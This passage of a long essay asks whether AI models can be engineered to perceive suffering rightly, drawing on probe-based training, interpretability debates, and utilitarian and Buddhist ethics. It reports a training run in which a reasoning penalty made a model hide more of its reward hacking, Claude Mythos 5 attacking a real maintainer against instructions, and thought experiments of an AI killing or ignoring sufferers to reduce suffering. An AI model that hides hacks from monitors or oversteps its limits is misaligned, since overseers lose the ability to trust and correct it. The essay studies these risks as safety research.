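2. Using these labels, the team trains one probe to find claims in Gemma's hidden states and another to estimate whether each claim is a hallucination.
3. When the second probe's estimate passes a threshold, Gemma reconsiders the claim and chooses to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
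4. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the result. Reinforcement learning then trains Gemma to score higher.

The scoring probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text that the trained model wrote. The trained model can therefore raise its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own hidden states.

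The complete system runs the probes while the model writes, inserts the model's corrections into the answer, and picks the best of 32 candidate corrections. It produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model.

| Where the reduction came from | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less to begin with | 10% |
| Later text improves once a correction appears in the answer | 35% |
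| Individual claims that the model corrects or retracts | 13% |

Only the first row shows a change in how the model behaves by itself. The untrained Gemma already made about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and its corrections inserted, so much of the gain comes from using the probes as monitors rather than as a reward.

The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The probe rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, and the team estimates that using Gemini for the same scoring would have cost about $344,000.

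A comparison with Gemma's own judgments supports the case for pointing especially well. The team asked Gemma to grade its corrections in words, on a scale from 1 to 10. When choosing among 256 candidates, the probes picked successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's grades did. Gemma's hidden states therefore carried information about which corrections were good that Gemma couldn't give when asked. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, suggests several reasons why a model might not use what it represents. The model may be unsure whether the user wants facts or fiction, earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the parts that check a fact may not connect well to the parts that state it. That poor connection resembles the gap between registering a harm and acting on it.

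But the designers still had to make choices at nearly every step. They used Gemini's verdicts to determine what counted as a hallucination and set the threshold at 0.7. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, they added a constraint to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40. They also multiplied the probe's score by two others, for whether the text was legible and whether it stayed on topic, because a probe for good corrections need not measure anything else people want from an answer. Each addition filled a gap in the reward, as designers of ordinary rewards also have to do.

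The reading was also imperfect, as one would expect of a proxy. In the team's published sample scores, one successful correction received 0.941 out of 1, and two failed ones received 0.785 and 0.003.

The frozen copy limits what this shows about shaping perception. Suppose the lender trained its assistant in the same way, with a distress probe on a frozen copy. The reward would favour letters that the probe scores as responding to distress when the frozen copy processes them. This is in effect a reward on the assistant's writing, and it would not require the assistant to represent the borrower's hunger any more strongly. Using a frozen copy protects the probe but gives up the original aim of directly controlling the representation.

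Hallucination is also a favourable case because Gemini could look up whether Grace Kelly's family had an estate called Kylemore Manor. Labels for how much weight a borrower's hunger deserves against their wish to be left alone would have to come from people's judgments, and the probe would reproduce those judgments, including the mistaken ones.

### Should anyone train on a model's internals?

Many AI safety researchers think developers should not use this kind of reward at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. He argued that developers should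 train only on a model's outputs, because they need a separate way to tell whether it is misbehaving, and training on that signal would make it unreliable.

Developers have started to depend on such readings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a hidden state into a readable description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Goodfire also sells its probes as monitors, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating as it happens. A developer who trained a model on these readings might no longer be able to use them to check the model.

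A related case concerns written reasoning rather than hidden states. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words about hacking became 61% less common during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

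If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks and thought the model was improving. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models can learn to hack more during training anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

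A reward for good reasoning, such as the one Laukkonen and colleagues propose, could go wrong in the same way as a penalty for bad reasoning.

#### The case for studying it

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the ban rests on a double standard. All training optimises a proxy for what developers want, and people accept this when the proxy is a model's behaviour. Whether hidden states are a worse target is an unsettled empirical question. The post also questions how much there is to lose, since researchers don't yet have a reliable lie detector. Interpretability uses many tools, so training that spoils one probe may leave other kinds of tool working.

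According to the post, such training is more likely to succeed when behaving well is easy, because training tends to find the easiest change that improves the score. The probe has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well at a task, but if behaving well is also easy, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. This fits Gemma, which could score well by admitting that it didn't know something. Goodfire found that after training, the probes worked as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the frozen copy's, and concluded that changing behaviour had been far easier than changing representations. Prasad and colleagues concede that this could change with more training. Good behaviour may be harder for the debt assistant to learn, because the lender also rewards it for recovering money.

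Critics who replied to the post don't accept that training on hidden states is equivalent to training on behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its hidden states, but one who trains on the hidden states and sees no sign of trouble has no deeper level left to check. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until somebody proves it harmful, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The post's author thinks the leading companies are unlikely to adopt the technique soon because it would complicate their training systems, while another commenter thinks the changes would take a few days. Interest in Goodfire has grown since then. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership.

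Another point from the discussion is that the technique may not be new. A reward model is often a language model with a linear readout on its final hidden state, which is nearly the definition of a probe. Developers who used RLHF have therefore been training on something like a probe for years. They usually ran it on a separate model, as Goodfire did with its frozen copy.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a deception detector can produce either honest models or deceptive models that the detector misses, and that training reliably produced honest ones with suitable settings.

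#### What compassion does differently

Byrnes accepts the warnings for language models but thinks human compassion works by a version of the forbidden technique. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward must therefore respond to something inside the person's model of the world. Byrnes asks why this reward doesn't teach people to stop believing that their friends are suffering.

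His answer is that brains store and update beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified picture, a desire is a weighted sum of beliefs about a plan:

desire = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *b*ᵢ

Suppose a friend owes me money, and I consider demanding it on Friday. I think there is an 80% chance that the friend would then go hungry, which I weight at −3, and I am certain that I would get my money, which I weight at +1. The total is −3 × 0.8 + 1 = −1.4, so I don't demand it. If I convinced myself that the chance of hunger was only 20%, the total would be −3 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.4, and I would demand the money. Claude Mythos 5 did something like this when it decided that the maintainer it was attacking was a simulated character.

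Byrnes argues that the brain limits such self-deception because reward changes the weights *w*, while beliefs *b* change according to how well they predict what happens. When the friend writes that the fridge is empty, my estimate goes back up, whatever I want to be true. A language model lacks this separation, since training on a probe can change the same parameters that produce the belief. Byrnes therefore thinks the straightforward method is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models.

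He doesn't claim that the brain's method is safe either. A plan that happens to avoid the reaction can still be rewarding, and people may then repeat it. In the discussion of his post, he adds that someone can keep an accurate picture of another person's feelings while that picture affects their own desires less, or not at all. He thinks this happens often, and it fairly describes the ruthless debt collector.

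Researchers might imitate the separation by controlling which parameters a reward can change. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests applying the reward only to parameters that hold desires, though nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Instead of penalising cheating when a monitor detects it during training, they confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they later delete. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The model has less incentive to fool the monitor, because the monitor's output determines which parameters are updated and isn't a score to maximise. Someone still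 has to specify what the monitor should count as cheating.

### What moving the problem gains

Shaping representations therefore moves the specification problem from a written objective to the choice of examples, strength and tests. This can still be worthwhile, partly because a developer can check a direction before it affects anyone, by testing it on pairs such as the messages about eating and smoking and discarding it if it fails. By contrast, the goblin reward looked reasonable to OpenAI until the model had already learned from it.

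Pointing also takes less foresight, since nobody has to list every sign of danger. The developer is left with a smaller, more manageable set of decisions, mostly about how much the signs should count, though these include the hardest ones.

These advantages are clearest when nobody trains the model on a probe's readings. A developer who amplifies a representation at run time can watch the effects, turn the strength down and remove the change, and can still use the probe that found the direction as an independent check. A developer who permanently changes the weights loses some of these advantages. They could preserve part of them by training on one probe and holding back several others, built from different examples and at different layers, provided that the probes don't all fail together.

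The main drawback is that the exchange rate between harm and autonomy becomes harder to see. A regulator can read a rule about customers in danger, but can't tell from a steering strength of 2 when the assistant will override a borrower's wishes. The developer could find out by giving the assistant a series of cases in which preventing the same harm takes away more and more of the borrower's autonomy, noting where it stops intervening, and repeating the series after each change of strength. For the assistant in the table, option B prevents 0.4 of harm, so with a weight of 1.5 the assistant should stop intervening once the extra loss of autonomy passes 0.6, and with a weight of 2 once it passes 0.8. The lender, its regulator and its customers could then argue directly about where that threshold should be.

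## Would an AI that finds suffering most salient try to end lives?

The weight an AI gives to harm also matters when the surest way to prevent suffering is to get rid of whoever would suffer. The debt assistant could not do this, but Laukkonen and colleagues want compassion to guide systems far more capable than their overseers. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether someone who cares only about reducing suffering should want to end all life.

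### A ruler with a painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that people should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a ruler who has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would cause no suffering and would prevent the suffering that people now alive would otherwise face before dying naturally, so a ruler who aimed only at the least suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart expects everyone to find this wicked. He argues that the same aim would also justify ordinary murder, because a man usually has so much toothache and illness ahead of him that a quick stab in the back would spare him pain overall. By this reasoning, relatives who mourned him would be making a mistake.

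Popper didn't think that suffering was all that mattered. Toby Ord points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper was proposing principles for public policy, and that he listed reducing suffering alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart replies that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which it couldn't do if the weapon had killed everyone. He adds that anyone who took the aim of least suffering seriously would let it override the other two principles. Popper could answer that people can hold several principles without always putting the same one first. But an AI might respect people's lives only because this usually reduces suffering, and it would then stop respecting them once killing reduced suffering more.

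### Counting happiness as well

Suppose an AI is responsible for ten beings who will each experience 3 units of suffering and 5 units of enjoyment over the rest of their lives. The AI could treat them, which would lower their total suffering from 30 to 12. It could also kill them painlessly, or kill them and create twenty new beings with lives like theirs.

| Option | Suffering | Enjoyment | Enjoyment minus suffering |
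|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Treat them | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| Kill them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace them | 60 | 100 | 40 |

An AI that minimises suffering kills the ten beings and creates no more. One that maximises enjoyment minus suffering, as traditional utilitarians recommend, prefers treating the beings to killing them without replacement. But it would rather replace them than treat them, because replacement gives a total of 40 and treatment gives 38.

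In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) uses replacement cases to argue that Smart's objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. He finds replacement the more objectionable of the two results. Killing to prevent something worse, such as putting down an injured animal, is among the killings people object to least, but creating extra happiness seems a poor reason to kill anyone. This defends negative utilitarians against their rivals, but the ten beings die under either theory, so an engineer can't make them safe just by adding happiness to what the AI counts.

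Knutsson also asks whether killing everyone would ever be the best choice in practice. If humans died out, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering also has strong reasons to cooperate with people who have other aims. These replies depend on current conditions, which a very powerful AI could change. It might be able to stop life from returning, and it would need other people's cooperation less.

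Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, reply that the objection doesn't apply to all the views critics direct it at. Some people who give priority to suffering also accept rights or rules against killing. Others count death itself, or the frustration of a wish to live, as a harm. If killing harms each of the ten beings by 2, the total harm is 20, and treatment is better because it leaves only 12. All these views avoid Smart's conclusion by counting something besides the amount of suffering. But a wish to live protects people less well than a right does, because an AI could try to talk them out of that wish.

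### An AI that argues for extinction

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that might try to end lives. It is altruistic, far better than people at science and moral reasoning, and fully respects the values its makers gave it, including happiness. It learns from its data that sentient beings suffer more than they realise, and that their lives almost always contain more suffering than happiness. It also notices that people consider it more urgent to relieve someone's pain than to make a contented person happier. It infers that people value minimising suffering above maximising happiness, whether or not they know it.

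The AI concludes that non-existence is best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth, because nobody can suffer from not existing. In Metzinger's account, people can't accept this because of "existence bias", a product of evolution that makes them do almost anything to stay alive.

Anti-natalists think people should stop having children, but they generally don't support killing anyone. Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and allows that its premise about suffering may be false. The AI might instead help people change their brains so that their lives went well, which he calls Scenario 2.

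Metzinger's AI arrives at the aim of minimising suffering by looking closely at how much beings suffer, whereas Smart's ruler has that aim from the start. Metzinger's scenario therefore challenges the hope that an AI will behave well once it sees suffering clearly.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor agrees that reducing suffering is extremely important, but he answers that the AI's conclusion depends on how its developers teach it ethics. If it learns people's values from what they choose, it will never treat their wish to go on living as a bias. If it works out what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it might, but the developers have to choose among many ways of working this out. Gloor favours a future that people with very different values can support, which he thinks probably rules out ending all births but could still include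 Scenario 2.

Metzinger compares existence bias to what the Buddha called *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence. If a developer borrowed from Buddhism, a model that learned to treat craving as a distortion might also learn to discount people's wish to live.

### Does Buddhist ethics lead to the same place?

Classical Indian philosophers discussed a group called the Saṃsāramocakas, or liberators from the cycle of rebirth, who supposedly killed insects and other creatures for the creatures' own good. Freschi (2012), in *The "Liberators from saṃsāra" (saṃsāramocaka)*, thinks they were probably only an imaginary opponent by the time the best-known philosophers wrote about them. Everyone agreed they were wrong, but they meant to help, so philosophers could use them to show that wanting to help others isn't enough to justify a practice.

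Śāntideva's argument that suffering has no owner seems to lead in the same direction. If there is suffering but nobody who has it, killing the ten beings removes 30 units of something bad and nobody loses anything. However, in a passage of the *Training Anthology* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Śāntideva also requires a bodhisattva to bring about all present and future happiness. On a consequentialist reading, this protects the ten beings from being simply killed, but not from being killed and replaced.

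The first precept, against killing, would protect them from both. For monks, the rule against killing a human being also covers praising death to someone. In one case, some monks praised death to a sick monk out of compassion, and he died early as a result. The Buddha ruled that they had committed an offence punishable by expulsion.

Damien Keown concludes from this case that a good motive can't make killing right, because the monks intended to destroy something basically good, a life. Gethin, in *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?*, disagrees about the reason. He finds in the Theravāda commentaries the view that nobody can intentionally kill out of compassion. The monks felt compassion at first, but they came to want the sick man's death without realising it, and the decisive intention came from aversion. Similarly, a king who smiles as he orders a thief's execution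 acts from aversion, though he may notice only his pleasure. Gethin thinks the aversion in a mercy killing is to the suffering itself. The killer ends it by removing the sufferer and so avoids facing it.

Keown's reading would be safer for an engineer to borrow because it rules out killing whatever the motive. Gethin describes a claim about how minds work, which may not apply to a machine because a machine might kill without aversion.

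Not all Buddhists treat the precept against killing as absolute. In *On the auspiciousness of compassionate violence*, Jenkins finds allowances for compassionate killing in major scriptures and in thinkers from several schools. In a story that Gethin discusses, the future Buddha kills a man who is about to murder 500 people, partly to save the man from hell. Killing one man in that situation is very different from killing everyone, but an AI could learn from such stories that enough compassion justifies killing.

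Buddhists don't cultivate compassion by itself, however. They practise it with loving-kindness, which is the wish for others to be happy, with joy in other people's happiness and good qualities, and with equanimity, which extends these attitudes to everyone equally. The ten beings show why the combination matters. Suppose the AI multiplies suffering by *c* and enjoyment by *j*, so that

value of treatment = 50*j* − 12*c*

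and killing has a value of 0. If a developer raises *c* to 5 and leaves *j* at 1, treatment is worth −10 and the AI kills. If the developer raises both to 5, treatment is worth 190. Killing wins only when *c* is more than about 4.2 times *j*. A developer who amplifies a model's representation of suffering should therefore consider amplifying its representation of happiness too.

This doesn't protect everyone. If ten other beings each suffered 3 and enjoyed 1, and nobody could treat them, an AI that weighted suffering and joy equally would still favour killing them, so these beings would need the precept. Adding up happiness also makes replacement attractive again. Joy in the happiness of particular people is less likely to have that effect, because replacing them would end the happiness the AI rejoices in. Equanimity makes the AI impartial, but impartiality doesn't rule out killing.

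### If there is no rebirth

Traditional Buddhists can also say that death doesn't end suffering, because rebirth follows it. Westerhoff thinks they need this answer. In *Buddhism without Reincarnation?* (2017), he argues that if the mind ended with the body, suicide would achieve the goal of the Buddhist path (quoted in Amod Lele, *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth*, Indian Philosophy Blog, 2017). He rejects that conclusion and keeps rebirth.

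Lele, who is a Buddhist, rejects rebirth instead. In *A Buddhist argument against rebirth* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2019), he argues that believing in rebirth is itself a way of clinging to the self. He avoids Westerhoff's conclusion by denying that the end of suffering is the only good. His main example of another good is joy, without which he thinks life would not be worth living (*Beyond the removal of suffering*, Indian Philosophy Blog, 2017).

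Without rebirth, Buddhists can't say that killing merely moves suffering into another life, or that the killer will suffer for it in a later one. They traditionally value human life because only humans can awaken, and they can still object that killing takes away a person's chance to do so. But this objection would fail if awakening were only the end of suffering, since death would end suffering too. Loving-kindness and joy don't depend on rebirth, and neither does Gethin's account of the motives for killing, which concerns the killer's mind at the time. The precept against killing doesn't have to depend on it either, but it then needs some support other than karma, such as Keown's claim that life is a basic good.

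Giving up belief in rebirth also removes some arguments for killing. *Compassionate Killing or Conflict Resolution?* describes Mahāyāna texts that justify killing a tyrant out of compassion, to spare him terrible future lives. If nobody has future lives, that justification fails, and so does the one attributed to the Saṃsāramocakas.

### Helping, killing and looking away

An AI can act only on the suffering it represents. If its objective is to reduce the amount of suffering it represents, it can also do that by no longer representing the ten beings.

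| Option | Real suffering | Represented suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Treat them | 12 | 12 |
| Kill them | 0 | 0 |
| Stop representing them | 30 | 0 |

An AI that minimises the suffering it represents would rather kill the sufferer or look away than help. It has no preference between killing and looking away, so it would probably do whichever is easier, which is usually looking away.

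The debt assistant could avoid seeing suffering without any unusual powers. It could ask borrowers to reply with only a date and an amount, so that it never received remarks about food, or it could pass difficult customers to another agency. Its distress readings would fall, and a developer who checked only those readings might think the borrowers were doing better. Gethin's account of aversion fits this system well, even if the system feels nothing, because it works only to remove its own contact with suffering.

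A developer could stop the AI from looking away by making it judge each plan by the real suffering it expects to follow. Looking away would then score badly, because the AI can predict beforehand that the ten beings' suffering will stay at 30. But killing them would still score best, because the AI correctly expects it to reduce real suffering to 0.

### Salience without minimising

Proponents of shaping perception can reply that they want suffering to get the AI's attention and prompt it to look for ways to help, not to make the AI a minimiser. Killing the ten beings wouldn't count as helping, because nobody would be left to be better off, and neither would looking away, which would change nothing for them. This reply works only if the AI sees the suffering as belonging to someone, which is a reason to prefer Murdoch's attention to particular people over Śāntideva's view of suffering as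 ownerless.

It is less clear that an AI would stay like this once it could make long plans. To plan, it has to compare possible futures, and if suffering stands out most in each one, the future with the least suffering will tend to look best. The AI could then act to minimise suffering even though nobody gave it that objective.

A stopping point wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI stops reducing suffering once the total falls below 15. It then has no reason to go further than treatment, but killing also meets the target, and the AI might choose it if it took fewer resources.

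An AI that works for months has to leave notes for itself and give instructions to other systems, which could also lead it to replace concern with a numerical target. "Look after these ten beings" might become "keep their suffering below 15", because another system can easily check a score. An AI that asked itself why it notices suffering so readily might also conclude that minimising suffering ranks above its other values, as Metzinger's AI did.

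Some utilitarians think people do the most good if they develop a character that would stop them from killing, even when a calculation favours it. Knutsson doubts that this holds for someone with the power to kill everyone, because the best character to have varies from person to person. If killing everyone really were the best act, it would probably be best for somebody, such as a president, to be prepared to do it. Calculating also seems most appropriate when the stakes are enormous. A very capable AI would have similar power, so it might abandon a rule against killing that it followed only because the rule usually reduces suffering.

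Salience without minimising therefore seems stable in a capable planner only if the AI gives independent weight to other things, especially people's own wishes and a rule against killing that doesn't depend on how much suffering the rule prevents. Human experience is somewhat encouraging, since doctors and nurses plan around suffering throughout their careers and very few conclude that their patients would be better off dead. Metzinger would attribute this to existence bias, which he thinks would not stop a fully rational AI from ending its own existence. Language models might have picked up some of this bias from human writing, but a developer couldn't count on it. Explicit rules strongly affect current models, but Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes disregarded the instruction not to attack, and a rule against killing would have to be far more reliable.

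## Is "perceiving rightly" a target an engineer could aim at?

"Perceiving rightly" can mean two things. An assistant represents a situation accurately if its hidden states carry true information, for example that a borrower has stopped eating. It weighs the situation well if that information affects its choice as much as it should. An engineer can check accuracy against the facts. Scoring the weight also requires a moral standard, because checking the facts doesn't establish how much the borrower's hunger should count against the lender's claim to be repaid.

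Models can judge harm accurately and still choose harmful options. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave leading models of the time the role of a manager who can meet a target only by harming people. In one scenario, raising crop yields causes minor injuries to farm workers. When asked directly how harmful the options were, the models gave answers that agreed with human judgments. Yet GPT-4o chose the harmless option only 44% of the time, and a small Qwen model 7%. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models perceive harm but give it the wrong priority.

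Murdoch would have resisted such a clean division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the separation of facts from values among the assumptions she rejected. It also includes the word "rude", which her friend Philippa Foot made famous as an example of a term that seems to both describe and evaluate. When the lender's agents called the night worker rude, they were wrong about her and also unfair to her. An engineer can check that she hung up at eight in the morning, but whether that was rude is partly a moral question.

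### Removing distortions instead of setting weights

If people weigh things badly only because something distorts their view, an engineer could remove the distortion without specifying the right weights. Buddhist ethics offers some support for this. As Garfield reads Śāntideva, vice always comes from confusion, so nobody who really knows what is right chooses what is wrong. Much of the confusion comes from a fear of death, which people suppress by living as though they and their possessions were permanent.

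Engineers can find some distortions without much moral theory. If an assistant responds differently to the same remark about food when the borrower's nationality changes, it is probably being unfair to someone. Claude Mythos 5 made a factual mistake when it persuaded itself that a real programmer was simulated. But correcting such faults doesn't determine how much an assistant cares about suffering overall. An assistant that gives everyone's hunger almost no weight can treat all borrowers alike and have no false beliefs. Śāntideva assumes that everyone wants to prevent suffering, but an engineer can't assume this of a model.

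People also disagree about what counts as a distortion. Murdoch mainly blames the ego, Blum adds stereotypes, and Metzinger's imagined AI treats the wish to go on living as a bias. A debt collector might say pity clouds people's judgment. Katsafanas describes a man, Allen, who reads websites claiming that feminism has wronged men and comes to see a harmless colleague as oppressive. Katsafanas also imagines a woman who reads websites about traditional wives and decides she should be subservient. She becomes more attentive to her husband, less selfish and, by her own account, clearer about what a wife is. Both could say they had seen through an illusion. We need a view about how men and women should treat each other to say that their vision got worse, which is the kind of moral standard that removing distortions was supposed to make unnecessary.

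### Is seeing enough to move anyone?

Even if everyone agreed on the standard for perceiving rightly, philosophers would still disagree about whether seeing a situation rightly is enough to make someone act. McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that virtue is a kind of perceptual capacity. On his view, a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason alone. Someone who also needed the prospect of a good reputation wouldn't be acting kindly.

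One of McDowell's examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Plenty of people could know both that the friend is in trouble and that the party will be fun. McDowell thinks the virtuous person differs in seeing the friend's trouble as the salient fact, and the party then stops counting as a reason at all. He calls this silencing, and contrasts it with weighing the party against the friend and finding that the friend matters more.

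Followers of David Hume reply that perception only tells people how things are, and that people also need a desire before they will act. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, compares a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg to a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries. Hunger directs attention to the strawberries and ways of paying for them, just as kindness directs attention to the man and ways of calling an ambulance. A slow queue annoys the hungry person much as a slow phone annoys the kind one. Both react more strongly when the object is more vivid, such as when the kind person can hear the man moaning. Since hunger is a desire, Sinhababu thinks the simplest explanation is that kindness is one too, specifically an aversion to other people's suffering. He explains silencing in a similar way, noting that people stop weighing the pleasures of a party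 once they know they won't be going.

If Sinhababu is right, salience is an effect of caring. An engineer who strengthens an AI's representation of suffering might then make suffering salient to the AI without making it care, like someone who gets a person to stare at strawberries without making them hungry.

The sadist is a hard case for McDowell. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports that everyday sadists enjoy watching others in pain, and that in the laboratory they will make sacrifices to do things such as putting a live bug in a grinder. Suffering is salient to them and affects their choices, but it attracts them. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2011) says that whether a sadist needs empathy to enjoy a victim's pain depends on whether "empathy" includes caring. If it only means feeling with someone, a sadist may have a great deal of it.

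The indifferent expert has the opposite fault. A doctor who assesses claims for an insurer may know exactly how a week without food harms the body and have no desire to prevent or cause that harm. Claude Mythos 5 looked something like this in the UK institute's replays, when it said an attack would harm a real person and attacked anyway.

McDowell replies that such people don't fully share the virtuous person's perception. He borrows Aristotle's idea that someone who acts badly may in a way perceive what a virtuous person would, but a desire to do something else clouds their appreciation of it. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains that on this view people discover salience in a situation rather than project it onto the situation. The expert sees that a man is hungry but misses that this is a reason to help him, while the sadist sees the man's hunger as an opportunity.

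This is more convincing for someone tempted by a party than for a sadist, who may be paying close attention. McDowell can say that the sadist is blind to the reason to help, but it is hard to say what this blindness is, apart from not being moved to help.

Language models give the Humean picture some support, at least as a description of models. One of the two nearly identical desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 led the model to describe a willingness to act, while the other led it to act, so a model can represent something without acting on it. McDowell could answer that if an engineer can separate a state from action in this way, the state was never a perception of salience. He may be right about people, but an engineer who accepted that answer would have little left to measure.

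### What McDowell's definition would cost

Suppose a probe finds a strong representation of the borrower's hunger and the assistant still demands payment on Friday. By McDowell's definition, the assistant hasn't seen the situation rightly. If it had offered a later date because the borrower was hungry, that would have been evidence that it had seen the situation rightly. The probe reading is the same in both cases, so the engineer can recognise success only from the assistant's conduct. That removes much of the appeal of aiming at perception, which engineers were supposed to be able to check before an assistant acts.

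Conduct can't settle the matter either. McDowell doubts that any set of rules could capture what virtue requires, and he uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, gets every number right up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Any run of correct answers is compatible with a later divergence like this. McDowell isn't worried about people, because their shared human nature and ways of life lead them to go on in the same way. Language models have learned from human writing, but nobody knows how much of that background they share, so an engineer has less reason to be confident that a model will go on as people do.

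McDowell also argues that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. Sometimes an action will upset one person, but what matters is another person's right to it. The threatening husband will be upset if the assistant refuses to give him his wife's address, and an assistant sensitive only to whether people are upset might give it to him. Real kindness requires a sense of fairness too. If McDowell is right, a representation of suffering can't be the whole target, however well an engineer isolates it.

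Engineers can get a more useful working definition from the Humean picture. An assistant gives someone's suffering the right kind of weight if strengthening its representation of that suffering makes it more likely to help, and weakening the representation makes it less likely to help. The sadist fails this test because strengthening the representation makes him less likely to help, and the indifferent expert fails because changing it hardly affects whether he helps. The definition doesn't specify how large the effect should be, so engineers still need the moral standard.

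### Does it have to feel like anything?

McDowell writes that a kind person "knows what it is like" to face a requirement of kindness. Garfield reads Śāntideva as describing experience throughout, and as holding that a vicious life feels terrible. If right perception requires experience, engineers can't knowingly aim at it, because there is no accepted way to tell whether a model experiences anything.

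But parts of both accounts don't depend on experience. McDowell uses his phrase to describe a reliable sensitivity. Garfield thinks that fear can govern people who aren't aware of it, and that their deepest pain may be unconscious. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, discussing whether Rousseau's fictional pupil Émile feels pity, says he doesn't need any particular sensation in his stomach. In the passage quoted in *Compassion and the moral emotions (Nussbaum)* (2021), she looks instead for a kind of thought and imagination in what he says and does. She is discussing a human, who presumably has experiences of some sort, so her point removes one requirement for pity but doesn't show that a machine could have it.

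A functional representation is enough for the borrower if it reliably leads to a later payment date and some groceries. It would not be enough for a Buddhist who practises partly to be free of suffering, since that aim makes sense only for a being that can suffer. Feelings may also serve functions in people that a model would have to perform in some other way, such as keeping a friend's trouble in mind for days.

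A model doesn't have to copy every feature of human feeling. People respond more to suffering they can see and hear, even when their beliefs about it stay the same. An assistant that responded this way could overlook the borrower's flat remark about food.

### Five tests

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of human-like failures in AI often need stronger evidence, and that the right kind of evidence depends on the claim. If a lender claims that its assistant writes kinder letters, the letters themselves are evidence. To claim that the assistant has come to perceive hunger better, the lender has to show that a representation changed and that this change made the letters kinder. Five tests would together make that stronger claim measurable.

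The assistant should detect distress in unfamiliar wording, such as "The cupboards are looking very minimalist this week," which mentions neither hunger nor money. Gupta and colleagues report that probes for deception can fail when researchers add a negation or change the subject, so a test of this ability should include negated sentences such as "I haven't missed a meal."

The assistant should also give the same suffering the same weight whoever has it. Researchers could test this by attributing the same remark to the lender's employee, a customer, a stranger and a person who has just insulted the assistant. People might not pass this test. *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity* reports that when 19 Jewish men watched likeable people and neo-Nazis receive painful injections, seeing the hated people in pain affected brain regions associated with reward as well as pain.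 Equal weight is a moral choice, since many people think they owe more to friends than to strangers. A developer could require equal weight for the suffering and specify any special duties separately.

Concern should be in proportion to the harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, developed a way to measure this and tried it on one model, Qwen2.5 32B. They asked it which of two harms was worse, for many pairs, and gave each harm a severity score *H* that best fitted the answers. The scores predicted the direction of 98% of the comparisons. They scored the importance of goals, *G*, in a similar way, and then made the model choose between doing a harm and losing a goal. Adding the two scores explained more than half of the variation in choices they had held back from the fit. In simplified form,

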